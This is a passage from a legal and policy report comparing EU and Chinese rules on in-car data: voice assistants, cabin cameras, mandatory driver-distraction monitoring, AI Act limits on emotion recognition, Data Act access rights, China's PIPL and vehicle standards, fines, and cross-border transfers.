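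By the same reasoning, the owner's request probably counts as health data about the owner, even though the owner is healthy. Google would then need explicit consent, and a general "I agree" during set-up might not be specific enough. Requiring explicit consent for every route to a hospital seems excessive when a driver only wants directions. The case for requiring it is much stronger if Google keeps a history of destinations.

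Inferences about someone are also personal data. If a company inferred that a car's owner had cancer, the owner could ask to see that record and have it corrected.

EU data protection law does not deal well with cases where the owner mentions someone else's illness. "Take me to Anna's flat, she starts chemotherapy tomorrow" contains health data about Anna, who has no contract with Google and has not consented, and the owner cannot consent for her. The assistant could limit the harm by deleting the second half of the sentence as soon as it has the address, but it would still lack a legal condition for processing the data.

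If the assistant starts by mistake and records a friend's remark, the EDPB considers it highly unlikely that either exception to the ePrivacy consent requirement applies, and an accidental activation does not count as consent. A company that finds such a recording during a review should delete it immediately and not use it for anything. This is hard to reconcile with Google's policy of treating accidental recordings as normal requests if Gemini responds.

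The friend may also be heard in the background when the user makes a deliberate request. The voice guidelines say designers should consider filters that keep only the user's voice. They also say companies should inform everyone whose data an assistant processes, including people who activate it by accident, but note that this "could be especially difficult to fulfil in practice".

If a child asks for a song, the assistant can process the spoken request to play it. Whether a contract can be the legal basis for this depends on national rules about children's contracts. If the basis is consent, a parent has to give or authorise it for a child under 16, though member states can set that age as low as 13.

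### Faces, voices and evidence of offences

A camera that only measures how far the driver's eyes are open does not process biometric data in the sense of Article 9 of the GDPR, because it does not identify anyone. The camera would process such data if it also recognised the driver in order to adjust the seat, so a software update that adds driver recognition could change its legal position.

Voice recognition is harder to limit to one person, because an assistant may have to analyse everyone's voice, including the friend's, to pick out the owner's. The EDPB suggests running voice recognition only when the user asks for it, for example by saying "identification", and creating and comparing voice models only on the device. It also tells companies to check that recognition works about equally well for different groups.

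Cabin data can also be evidence of an offence. Using a handheld phone at the wheel is illegal in most of the EU, so a log of drivers looking at their phones could incriminate them. The EDPB says that, with few exceptions, companies may not process such data outside the car. It also says that answering police requests is not, on its own, a legitimate purpose for collecting personal data, though a carmaker may hand over data it already has if national law allows.

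In its *Response to EDPB draft Guidelines on connected vehicles and mobility-related applications* (2020), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE argues, contrary to the Board, that the GDPR restricts data about actual convictions and offences, not every record from which someone might infer an offence. Speed and location can reveal speeding, so the Board's reading could restrict much ordinary driving data. The objection is weaker for a system designed to detect phone use, since its log is much closer to an accusation than speed or location data is.

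### What carmakers and technology companies object to

Industry groups made their main objections to the draft guidelines in 2020. DIGITALEUROPE argued that the Board relied too much on consent and gave companies no practical way to inform drivers they have no relationship with. The European carmakers' association, ACEA, told Just Auto that cars differ from smartphones because several people use the same car. It also said a carmaker should become a controller or processor only once data leave the car.

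In its final guidelines, the European Data Protection Board warns of "low-quality" consent in cars and acknowledges the difficulty of asking for consent from people who rent or borrow a vehicle, or buy one used. But it compares a car to a personal computer, where data remains personal even if several people share the machine.

The difficulty of getting consent from everyone in a car is a better reason to collect less data than to ask for consent less often. A carmaker doesn't need consent to answer a request or, in most cases, to give a warning inside the car. It needs consent mainly to upload data for its own purposes. If it can't ask the passengers, it can leave their recordings in the car and still provide everything they asked for.

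The industry's case is stronger for data that reveal little about anyone. Because the ePrivacy rule covers information of any kind, a carmaker may need the same permission to count seat-belt sensor failures as to record audio. DIGITALEUROPE reasonably complained that such a rule could block harmless uses without helping drivers. ACEA made a similar point about deleting data, since mechanics need fault codes to repair a car.

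DIGITALEUROPE agrees with the Board that the GDPR does not cover the processing of data that stay in the car, but thinks the reason is that no company is processing anything. This dispute matters less than it seems, because carmakers benefit from keeping data in the car under either view. The Board's draft also had a case study on personal data left in rental cars, which DIGITALEUROPE criticised and the Board dropped from the final version. The 2026 checklist covers the problem again, and tells companies to consider whether the next driver could see the previous one's locations or calls.

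### Enforcement

National data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both owners and passengers can complain to them.

Authorities have used these powers to fine companies over data from cars. In 2022 the authority in Lower Saxony, Germany, fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a test car whose cameras filmed the surrounding traffic. The car had no signs to inform other road users, and Volkswagen had not done an impact assessment. The same year, the French authority fined the rental company Ubeeqo €175,000 for recording its cars' locations about every 500 metres and keeping the data too long.

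Neither case concerned recordings of people inside a car, but both suggest that authorities will act over failures to inform people, missing risk assessments and excessive storage. These problems could easily arise with cabin cameras too. Enforcement is probably harder for cabin data because passengers can't see it being uploaded, whereas a roof camera is visible to road users.

### Sending data outside the EU

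A carmaker that sends cabin data from the EU to its headquarters in the United States or China needs more than a legal basis for using the data. The EDPB points to Chapter V of the GDPR, which allows such a transfer in three main situations:

1. The European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately.
2. The company provides safeguards, such as standard contract terms approved by the Commission, and people can enforce their rights. The company also has to check that local law does not undermine these safeguards.
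3. A narrow exception applies, such as explicit consent from someone who knows the risks. The exceptions suit occasional transfers better than a continuous stream from thousands of cars.

EU rules on transferring personal data abroad apply even to data stored in Europe if staff elsewhere can open the files. In 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because employees in China had remote access to European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data were equally well protected there. A Chinese carmaker whose engineers can view European cabin clips from China would also have to show this. China has its own rules on exporting car data.

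### Proposed changes to the rules

The European Commission proposed changes to both layers in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). These changes are not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only then (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, according to noyb's *Ranking*. A separate part of the package, on the AI Act, has been in force since July.

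The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected this. The change could have mattered for cars, because an analytics company that held only a VIN might have argued that it could not identify anyone.

The two institutions also disagree about consent. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* describes the Commission's plan to move the rules on personal data in people's devices into the GDPR and allow more uses without consent. The Council would keep the ePrivacy rules but lengthen the list of exceptions. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, counts six, including measuring the performance of adverts, provided the company does not use profiling or data about past visits.

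The rules for logging in by face or voice could also loosen. The Commission proposed allowing biometric identity checks without explicit consent if the data stay under the person's sole control, according to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus a victory for technology or commerciality*. An encrypted face or voice template on the driver's own phone would probably qualify, but one stored in a family car might not if another driver can delete it or manage the account.

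The outcome matters especially to people who drive for work. Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights as workers. A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights, according to an article of 17 November listed on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

For in-car assistants, the most important change is that the Council's text would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent, though people could object. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls this legal basis shaky. If the ePrivacy rules stay in force, a carmaker would probably still need consent to fetch recordings from a car just for training. It is less clear whether a company would need consent to train on speech already sent from the car so that the assistant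 could answer a request. The EDPB's current guidelines require fresh consent for such reuse, but a company could argue that the new rule makes this unnecessary. A right to object would do little for a passenger who may not know that the assistant recorded anything.

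## EU rules on driver monitoring, emotion recognition and access to vehicle data

Since July 2026, EU law has required almost every newly registered new car to monitor its driver and warn them when they are distracted, usually using a camera. The warning system must delete its data immediately and keep it from third parties. These limits apply even if the driver consents to wider use, but they cover only the warning system, not other software that uses the same camera.

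### Which warnings are compulsory

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) introduced two warnings in stages:

| Warning | Newly approved models | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Distraction | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |

The dates apply to vans, buses and lorries as well as cars. Vehicles already on the road do not need either system. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) deals separately with distraction warnings in small-series and special-purpose vehicles.

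The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires cars to warn a driver who reaches level 8 on a nine-point scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". Under the regulation, the system detects drowsiness mainly from the way the car moves. A sleepy driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, abrupt ones, and wanders more within the lane. Carmakers may add bodily measurements only as a secondary signal, so filming drivers' eyelids to detect drowsiness goes beyond what this law requires.

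To detect distraction, the car has to estimate where the driver is looking. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) normally require a warning once the driver has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. "Down" means roughly 30 degrees or more below eye level, which covers the driver's lap but not necessarily a phone at the top of the steering wheel, as in the Philadelphia crash.

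The official spot check can use a single test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. Carmakers may include drivers with these features but do not have to, so the check does little to show whether the system works for people who wear glasses.

Drivers have only partial control over the monitoring. They cannot turn off the drowsiness system, though the carmaker may let them silence its warnings. For distraction, the carmaker can let drivers turn off the whole system or only the warnings. In some cars, the camera may therefore keep monitoring a driver who has silenced the alarm. Anything the driver has turned off comes back on when the car next starts, with a short grace period for drowsiness warnings in some cars.

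### What "closed loop" means

Article 6(3) of the 2019 regulation sets three limits on both warning systems:

- They may not continuously record or keep any data beyond what they need for their purpose "within the closed-loop system".
- Third parties may never have access to the data.
- The systems must delete the data immediately after processing.

The technical rules also forbid driver monitoring systems from identifying anyone. A distraction system can analyse pictures of a driver's face, but not to work out who is driving.

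The regulation does not define "closed loop" for these warnings. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* partly explains the term for a different device, the compulsory crash recorder, in which new data must overwrite the old. For a distraction warning, the term most naturally means that images go from the camera to the software, the result goes to the alarm, and no data leaves this path. The Drive's *In-Car Cameras Are Now Required in Europe. US Isn't Far Behind* gives a similar interpretation, but warns that requiring a closed loop is very different from enforcing one. Regulators could monitor the data a car sends out, though encryption would limit what they learned, as it did for the Northeastern researchers.

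*The New Car Safety Rules of the GSR* (Ritsema van Eck and Vellinga, 2022) points out other problems with the wording. Article 6(3) does not specify who counts as a third party. It also seems to conflict with the rules for crash recorders, which must store inputs from the car's safety systems and can make them available to national authorities. If a driver was looking at a phone just before a crash, the crash recorder rules seem to require the car to save that information, while Article 6(3) seems to require the car to delete it.

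Ritsema van Eck and Vellinga would resolve this conflict by disregarding the special data rules, including Article 6(3), and relying on the GDPR. I think drivers would lose too much protection. The GDPR often lets a company use data if the person consents, and an insurer or employer can pressure a driver to consent. Article 6(3) has no exception for consent. Their own analysis also gives a reason to keep it. They argue that data about a driver's fitness to drive are health data, and that a law requiring companies to process such data must contain specific safeguards. Article 6(3) is one of those safeguards. A narrow exception for the last few seconds before a crash would resolve the conflict with less loss of protection.

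### When an assistant shares the camera

The technical rules expressly allow the distraction system to use cameras that are already in the car, so sharing a camera is not a breach in itself. What matters is where each program's data go. The answers below are my reading of the rules, since no court has ruled on them:

| What the car does | Does it fit the closed-loop rule? |
|---|---|
| The assistant speaks the distraction warning, using software in the car | Yes, since the rules allow spoken alerts |
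| One camera feeds two separate programs, and the warning system deletes its own data | Probably |
| The warning system tells the assistant that the driver is tired, and the assistant suggests a café | Probably not, since this is a new purpose |
| The assistant uploads the warning system's result so that a language model can write a remark | Almost certainly not |
| A separate program recognises the driver and adjusts the seat | Probably, but the GDPR usually requires explicit consent |

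The second arrangement leaves a large gap. The warning system may delete an image within a fraction of a second while the assistant keeps a copy. The GDPR and the ePrivacy rules still apply to that copy, but the stricter protection of Article 6(3) does not. Parliament and the Council could close the gap by extending Article 6(3) to all images from a camera that a car needs for a compulsory warning.

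Hands-free driving may create another gap in the closed-loop rule. The distraction warning can switch itself off while the car helps with steering and speed, provided that the driving system has suitable monitoring of its own. Article 6(3) does not mention this replacement monitoring, so a European carmaker could argue that the rule does not cover recordings like those Ford's BlueCruise made before the two US crashes. The carmaker would still need to justify such recordings under the GDPR.

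### How the AI Act separates feelings from fatigue

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines an emotion recognition system as AI that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data is broader than the one in the vehicle rules and covers data from technical processing of someone's face, voice or behaviour, even if the software never identifies them.

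The preamble to the AI Act lists sadness, anger and amusement among the emotions covered by its definition of emotion recognition. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect tired drivers to prevent accidents as an example. Detecting an obvious smile or a raised voice is also excluded, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion. A camera system that measures drooping eyelids therefore falls within the definition if it reports that the driver is sad rather than tired.

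Treating fatigue differently from emotion is reasonable, since fatigue is easier to verify and more directly linked to crashes, and the preamble cites doubts about the reliability of emotion recognition. But a supplier could try to avoid the rules by renaming a mood score "alertness", so regulators should look at what the software measures and how people use the result.

An assistant that infers sadness from a trembling voice is using emotion recognition. One that reads "I've had an awful day" in a transcript and replies sympathetically probably is not, because words alone are not biometric data. A model that processes the audio directly may use both the words and the tone of voice, and even its developers may struggle to tell which produced the reply.

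Three sets of rules follow from the definition:

1. **A ban at work and in education.** Since February 2025, nobody may use AI to infer people's emotions there, or sell it for that purpose, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines from the same month read "safety" as protecting life and health, not property, and do not allow general monitoring of workers' stress. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover.
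2. **A duty to inform.** Where emotion recognition is legal, its "deployer", the organisation using it, must tell the people exposed to it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment did not postpone it, as *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, confirms.
3. **High-risk duties.** These include managing risks, using suitable training data, keeping records and allowing human oversight.

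The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including emotion recognition and software that evaluates workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

A drowsiness alarm in a car will not automatically have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements in August 2028. Vehicles are in a part of the Act's product list to which most high-risk duties do not directly apply, although future vehicle laws are supposed to include equivalent requirements. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by the European transport technology partnership ERTICO, omits this special rule. Its use of "vehicle safety components" as an example of what the requirements will cover from August 2028 is therefore misleading for cars.

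Most assistant functions probably fall outside the safety category. Under the amended definition, software that serves only convenience or user assistance has no safety function. It can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, which is unlikely for a seat heater but plausible for an assistant that can control the car's speed.

### Four cases

| Case | Emotion recognition? | Does the workplace ban apply? |
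|---|---|---|
| A private car detects sadness and plays music | Yes, if it uses the face or voice | No |
| A delivery van scores the driver's mood | Yes, if it uses the face or voice | Yes |
| A taxi warns its driver of drowsiness | No | No |
| A ride-hailing firm reviews cabin video | Only if software infers feelings | Yes, if it infers the driver's feelings |

The music feature in the private car is legal, but will probably count as high-risk under the AI Act from December 2027 because it evaluates someone's emotional state. It could then face heavier duties than a drowsiness alarm, although a wrong song is much less dangerous than a missed warning. Carmakers that sell at least one unit of the same type and model of AI system before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting these duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. A major software update could count as a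 significant change.

It is also unclear who has to tell passengers about emotion recognition. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a private owner has no such duty. The carmaker might count as the deployer if it runs the feature as an online service, but probably not if everything happens inside the car. In that case, passengers could have no right under the Act to be told. A simple solution would be to require the car to show when emotion recognition is on.

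The delivery company might defend its mood score by arguing that angry drivers crash more often. That argument could support a warning that only the driver receives, if there were good evidence that such warnings prevented crashes. It is a poor defence for a score that a manager uses to set bonuses, even if the company calls the system a safety tool.

Vice reported in 2021 that Amazon delivery drivers in the United States had to accept AI cameras in their vans or lose their jobs. Some said they lost bonuses because other drivers' mistakes, such as cutting in front of them, were counted against them. Amazon said that accidents had fallen by 48% in a trial. That would be a large benefit, but the figure is the company's own, and cameras that prevent crashes can still treat individual drivers unfairly. The cameras monitored driving and distraction, not mood, so the EU's ban on emotion recognition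 would not have stopped them.

The taxi's built-in alarm is legal and, in a new car, compulsory. The taxi firm is almost certainly a third party, so it isn't allowed to receive the alarm's data. But if the firm installs a separate camera that reports drowsiness to a dispatcher, the closed-loop rule probably doesn't apply, because it covers systems that carmakers must build into vehicles. At the false alarm rate in the earlier example, a taxi driver who worked 1,500 hours a year and was never drowsy would get 1,800 false alarms a year. If the firm used the camera's alarms to evaluate its drivers, the software would be high-risk from December 2027, and the firm would have to tell the drivers before using it. Until then, drivers would depend mainly on the GDPR and national employment law for protection.

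The ride-hailing firm's position under the AI Act depends on whether an employee or software reviews the video. If an employee watches a clip after a complaint, the Act does not apply, and the recording may help the driver, as it did for the man who refused to make an illegal U-turn. If software searches every trip for bad behaviour and rates drivers, it falls into the high-risk category. Software that scored only passengers' anger would not break the workplace ban, because the ban protects only workers. But a wide-angle camera films both passengers and driver, so the firm would have to ensure that the software never assessed the driver.

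In *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment of In-Car Video*, Anu Talus (2025), who chaired the EDPB, wrote that national rules on in-car cameras differ, which makes consistent enforcement harder. She said organisations using these cameras should assess their own legal role and the risks. She also pointed to the GDPR's restrictions on decisions made entirely by machines, which do not cover decisions a person makes with a machine's help. A firm could exploit this by having an employee approve every driver suspension the software recommends, so regulators should ask how often the employee disagrees.

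The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is giving ride-hailing drivers more specific protection. It bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and requires a human to decide whether to suspend an account. An always-on microphone that analysed a driver's phone call to a relative would be hard to reconcile with these rules, even if the driver had accepted it in a contract.

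### What the Data Act lets car users obtain

The closed-loop rule keeps some data inside the car, while the Data Act helps people obtain data held by the carmaker. Mondaq's *The automotive industry is rapidly transforming through digital technologies* describes the Act's two main rights, to access the data and to share them with others. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025. A "user" can be the car's owner, or a person or company with a contractual right to use it, such as a renter, but is not normally a passenger.

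Users can get the data free of charge, and continuously where this is relevant and technically feasible. They can also tell the carmaker to send the data to a garage, an insurer or another company. They cannot use this right to send data to the companies that run the largest online platforms, such as Google's parent company, even if Google already supplies the car's assistant.

The right covers data that the carmaker has or can obtain without disproportionate effort. The Commission's guidance on vehicle data, published on the day the Act began to apply, separates raw and lightly processed data, which users can obtain, from data that software has inferred, which they can't. Applied to cabin data, this gives the following results:

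| Data | Can the user obtain them under the Data Act? |
|---|---|
| Speed, location or seat-belt status | Yes, if the carmaker can readily obtain them |
| A spoken command to heat a seat | Probably the command, since the Act covers assistants when they interact with the car |
| A conversation with the assistant about an illness | Probably not, since it is unrelated to using the car |
| Images that the distraction system has deleted | No |
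| A stored cabin recording | Unclear |
| A drowsiness or mood score | Probably not, since software inferred it |

It is unclear whether the Data Act covers recordings, because its preamble lists audio among the things a sensor can measure but excludes audio and video content. Microphone readings of road noise seem to count as sensor data, but recorded conversations are more likely to count as content. The Act also excludes inferred data, such as a mood score. This matters less to people who want to check their own record, because they can still request the data under the GDPR, but they cannot use the Data Act to send it to a rival service.

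### How one user's right can expose another occupant

Under the Data Act, when a user requests personal data about someone else, the carmaker may release them only with a valid legal basis under the GDPR. It must also meet the conditions for sensitive data and access to devices where they apply. For example, if a man owns the car his wife drives and asks for a continuous feed of its location, he is the user, but the data describe her movements, so the carmaker would need a legal basis to give them to him.

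The carmaker often cannot tell whose data it is releasing. Its records may show only one account and one vehicle identification number, and the person requesting the data can claim to have been driving. If the carmaker demands proof, it may have to collect more data about who drives the car, perhaps with face recognition. If it refuses every request for data from a shared car, most families will lose a useful right of access. It would be better to treat a continuous location feed more cautiously than a list of fault codes, and to show everyone in the car when a feed is on.

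Employers can be users too. A delivery company that owns its vans could request their speed, braking and location data, including where drivers stopped, but the closed-loop rule prevents it from getting the built-in distraction warning's camera data about drivers' gaze. For the data it can request, the company would still need a legal basis under the GDPR and would have to follow national employment law.

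## China's rules for data collected inside cars

China treats recordings of people inside a car as sensitive personal information, and companies usually need a person's separate consent to process them. In the EU, the same recording gets extra protection only if it is used to identify someone or reveals something such as an illness. But China's most detailed limits on cabin data are in voluntary standards, and several of its binding rules concern national security more than privacy.

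### The 2021 privacy law and car rules

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, is China's general privacy law. It resembles the GDPR but doesn't let companies use their legitimate interests to justify processing personal data, so consent matters more. The Provisions on the Management of Automobile Data Security, in force since October 2021, apply similar ideas to carmakers, suppliers, dealers, repairers and ride-hailing companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Provisions with four other government bodies. If the Provisions conflict with the PIPL, the PIPL should take priority, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *China's Car Privacy and Security Regulation is Effective on October 1, 2021* (2021).

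The Provisions define sensitive personal information as information whose leak or misuse could lead to discrimination against someone or seriously harm their safety or property. Their examples include location tracks, audio, video, images and biometric features.

The best-known part of the Provisions is a set of four principles:

1. **Process data in the car**, unless there is a real need to send them out.
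2. **Do not collect by default.** The driver has to turn collection on.
3. **Use no more precision than the function needs.** A camera that checks whether a seat is occupied does not have to be sharp enough to read a passenger's messages.
4. **Anonymise or de-identify data as far as possible.** Someone with extra information can reverse de-identification, but nobody should be able to reverse anonymisation.

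The state only "advocates" these principles (China Justice Observer, *Provisions on the Administration of Automotive Data Security (for Trial Implementation)*, 2021), so a carmaker that ignores them does not automatically break the law. *China Issues New Rules on Data Security in Auto Industry* (Schaub, Zhao and Fu, 2021) advises companies to follow them anyway, because Chinese regulators often base the improvements they demand on such principles.

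The duties for sensitive personal information do bind companies. A company must:

- have a purpose that directly serves the person, such as safety or navigation
- explain why it needs the data and how this affects the person
- get separate consent, meaning consent to this use alone, and let the person choose how long it lasts
- show when it is collecting data and offer an easy way to stop, as far as safe driving allows
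- delete the data within ten working days if the person asks.

The rules are stricter for biometric data. A company may collect data on fingerprints, voiceprints, faces or heart rhythms only to make driving safer, and only if it has a sufficient need.

In the example trip to the cancer clinic, the friend's recorded voice would be sensitive even if the friend talked only about the weather. A company that wanted to keep the recording would normally need the friend's consent, not just the owner's. A parent would have to consent for the child, because the PIPL treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. The Provisions do not explain how a car should get a passenger's consent, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is not always clear whom their term "individuals" covers.

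### What changed from the draft

The CAC had published a draft in May 2021, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Several Provisions on the Management of Automobile Data Security (Draft for Comment)* (2021). It was stricter about consent, but looser about biometric data:

| Subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| How long consent lasts | One trip, ending when the driver leaves the seat | The person can choose |
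| Deletion on request | Within two weeks, for drivers | Within ten working days, for any individual |
| Biometric data | Allowed for convenience or security, with an alternative | Allowed only for driving safety, if necessary |
| Entertainment | A permitted purpose for sensitive data | Not mentioned |
| Data that could prove illegal driving | Sensitive | Not mentioned |
| Storage in China | All personal information and important data | Important data; other laws cover the rest |

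Asking for consent on every trip would have irritated drivers, and many would soon have agreed without reading the request. But it would have helped people who borrow a car, because the previous driver's choice would no longer have applied. The final deletion rule is better for passengers because people other than the driver can now request deletion. The deadline has hardly changed, since ten working days are usually two weeks.

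The draft would also have let owners search the sensitive information their car had collected. Dropping this provision probably helped privacy, since an owner could have used it to check on a spouse.

The final list of purposes omits entertainment, which matters for assistants that chat and choose music. Because the list ends with "etc.", the Future of Privacy Forum thinks entertainment may still qualify. Schaub and colleagues advise caution until regulators clarify the point.

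### When cabin data may leave the car

Chinese standards add detail to the rules. "GB" marks a national standard, and "T" means it is recommended. A company does not have to follow a GB/T standard unless a law, contract or mandatory standard requires it to.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2022), GB/T 41871-2022, has the most specific rules for cabin data. Cameras, microphones, infrared sensors and fingerprint sensors should stay off until the driver presses a physical or on-screen button. The car may then save that choice. Even a wake-word detector would have to stay off until the driver turned on the microphone.

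EU law requires distraction warnings to turn back on whenever the car starts, the opposite of China's default. The EU's approach seems better for this function, because the warnings cannot work with the camera off, and a camera that deletes its images at once intrudes little on privacy. China's default is better for an assistant's microphone, which a driver can do without.

The Chinese standard allows cabin data to leave the car in only five situations:

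- The car needs outside help to recognise a spoken command.
- The user wants to view the cabin remotely or store recordings in the cloud.
- A commercial transport vehicle has to send data to its company's monitoring platform, a public platform or a regulator.
- A vehicle such as a taxi or bus has to send data to the authorities that supervise it.
- Law enforcement agencies require data after a road accident.

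The rules require the consent of the person whose data are involved in the first two situations but do not mention it in the last three, so a taxi passenger may have less control than someone in a friend's car.

The exception for speech covers only recognising commands for the car in real time, such as a request to warm a seat. The company must delete both the original data and the results as soon as the function is complete. The exception does not clearly cover a conversation about chemotherapy, or an assistant that remembers what people said last month. The standard came out in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT, when most in-car assistants only took commands.

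Other parts of the standard would also limit today's assistants. Companies should not offer "always allow" for sensitive data, and the standard suggests choices such as allowing access once or for seven days, three months or a year. In principle, companies should also not use sensitive personal information to improve their services or develop new products. The words "in principle" leave room for exceptions, but the rule is much stricter than Google's default settings for Gemini, which let the company train its models on the text of conversations.

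The standard also specifies in unusual detail what people should be told. A flashing or steady icon should show when the car is collecting video, sound or location data, with a different icon for each. Companies should give a definite storage period, such as 30 days, so a promise like Tesla's to keep data only as long as necessary would not be enough. They should also name the city where they keep the data. Carmakers should tell users every year what data their cars send out.

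A later standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *General requirements of vehicle data* (GB/T 44464-2024), seems more flexible about speech. It allows personal information to leave the car if the person agrees, and it doesn't limit this to spoken commands, so it could also allow conversations with a language model in the cloud. It keeps the ban on permanent consent and the ten-day deadline for deletion. It also prohibits making a face or fingerprint the only way to log in.

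Under the 2024 standard, cars should not send personal information directly abroad, but users can still visit a foreign website or install an app that sends data overseas. *China Releases General Requirements for Vehicle Data*, from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, describes the same exception.

Part of the voluntary standard GB/T 44464-2024 may bind carmakers through China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024. Code of China, a service that translates standards, lists GB/T 44464-2024 among the documents that form part of the mandatory standard. Only the passages that the mandatory standard relies on become binding this way, so a carmaker could still ignore the others. The mandatory standard has applied to newly approved models since January 2026, and models already on sale have until 2028 to comply.

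### Face recognition and human-like assistants

China's measures on face recognition, which took effect in June 2025, can apply to cars, although they were not written for them. They require companies to keep face data on the device that collected it, unless the person gives separate consent or the law provides otherwise. Companies must also offer people who refuse face recognition another way to log in.

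Like Article 9 of the GDPR, these measures should not affect a drowsiness camera that doesn't identify the driver. A car that recognises its driver would have to comply with both these measures and the 2021 Provisions. GB/T 41871 treats identity checks as a safety purpose, which could justify face recognition to prevent theft. Recognising a child in the back seat to play her favourite song, as in Nvidia's birthday scenario, would be much harder to justify.

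In December 2025, the CAC proposed rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. NIO's NOMI, with its expressive face and "emotional engine", seems to fit that description, while a plain voice command system does not. The draft would require providers to let users delete their conversations, to get separate consent before training models on them, and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. An interruption at a fixed time could do more harm than good on a long drive, when an assistant may help by keeping a tired driver talking.

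### What the voluntary tests check

The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers and CNCERT/CC, a national cybersecurity centre, test cars against some of these requirements. In April 2024, they listed 76 models that met four requirements. In August 2025, they listed 49 models from 13 manufacturers that met five, and they published another round in December.

OSW's *Smartphones on wheels*, a report by the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, describes the five requirements:

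| Requirement | What the testers check |
|---|---|
| Anonymise images from outside | The car detects at least 90% of faces and number plates, then obscures them |
| Process cabin data in the car | Nothing leaves without consent, and the car sends no personal data directly abroad |
| Do not collect by default | The driver has to turn on collection, can withdraw consent and can delete stored data |
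| Tell people clearly | The car explains what it collects and shows when it is collecting |
| Use suitable precision | Sensors do not cover more area or detail than the function needs |

The last requirement was new in 2025. A pass is useful evidence that a model's settings and data transfers met the requirements during the test, and is better than relying on a privacy policy. The test of what data leaves the car addresses a question the Northeastern researchers could not fully answer.

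A pass doesn't show what a company does with data once it has left the car with consent. A later software update could also change the car's behaviour. One of the two testers is the carmakers' association, which has reason to be lenient. Because taking part is voluntary, a model missing from the list has not necessarily failed.

Some companies may be under pressure to take these voluntary tests. Before Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y passed in 2024, the company's cars faced informal bans near government buildings, military sites and some airports. In 2023, staff at Yueyang airport said they kept Teslas out because the cars could film their surroundings after the owner had left. Tesla said it had sought certification so that its cars could enter more of these places. The main concern behind the bans was filming outside the car rather than recording in the cabin.

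C-ICAP, a separate rating scheme for connected cars, added a privacy assessment in its 2024 version. According to C-NCAP, testers simulate attacks on a car's Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and digital key, and assess how well the car protects personal information. The simulated attacks could reveal security flaws that a check of consent settings would miss.

### Penalties

China's best-known privacy penalty against a transport company mostly concerned a phone app. In July 2022, the CAC fined DiDi, the country's largest ride-hailing company, 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). The fine was about 4.6% of DiDi's 2021 revenue, close to the PIPL's maximum of 5%. The CAC also fined two executives 1 million yuan each.

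The CAC's list of DiDi's violations included collecting about 12 million screenshots from users' phones, 107 million records of passengers' faces, and 153 million home and work addresses. The violation most closely linked to equipment in cars was the collection of 167 million precise locations, some of them while a phone was connected to DiDi's in-car recorder. The CAC did not list cabin audio or video among the violations.

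An earlier case also concerned data collected outside cars. In 2021, authorities in Shanghai fined a local subsidiary of the carmaker XPeng 100,000 yuan because cameras in its showrooms had collected about 430,000 images of faces without customers' consent. The fine was roughly a quarter of a yuan per image, which is little deterrent for a large company.

These cases suggest that Chinese authorities take the protection of face and location data seriously, though penalties vary enormously. The cases are weak evidence of how closely anyone checks the microphones and cameras in private cars.

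### Sending car data abroad

A carmaker sending cabin data out of China has to follow guidelines that eight government bodies published on 3 February 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* translates them. Letting staff abroad open files stored in China also counts as a transfer, much as it did in the EU's case against TikTok.

The procedure depends on how many people's data the company has sent abroad since 1 January of that year:

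| Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people | No exemption for small numbers | None |
| 100,000 to 999,999 people | Fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| 1 million people or more | 10,000 people or more | Government security assessment |

Cabin audio and video are sensitive personal information, so sending even one person's recording out of China normally requires a standard contract with the recipient or certification by an approved body.

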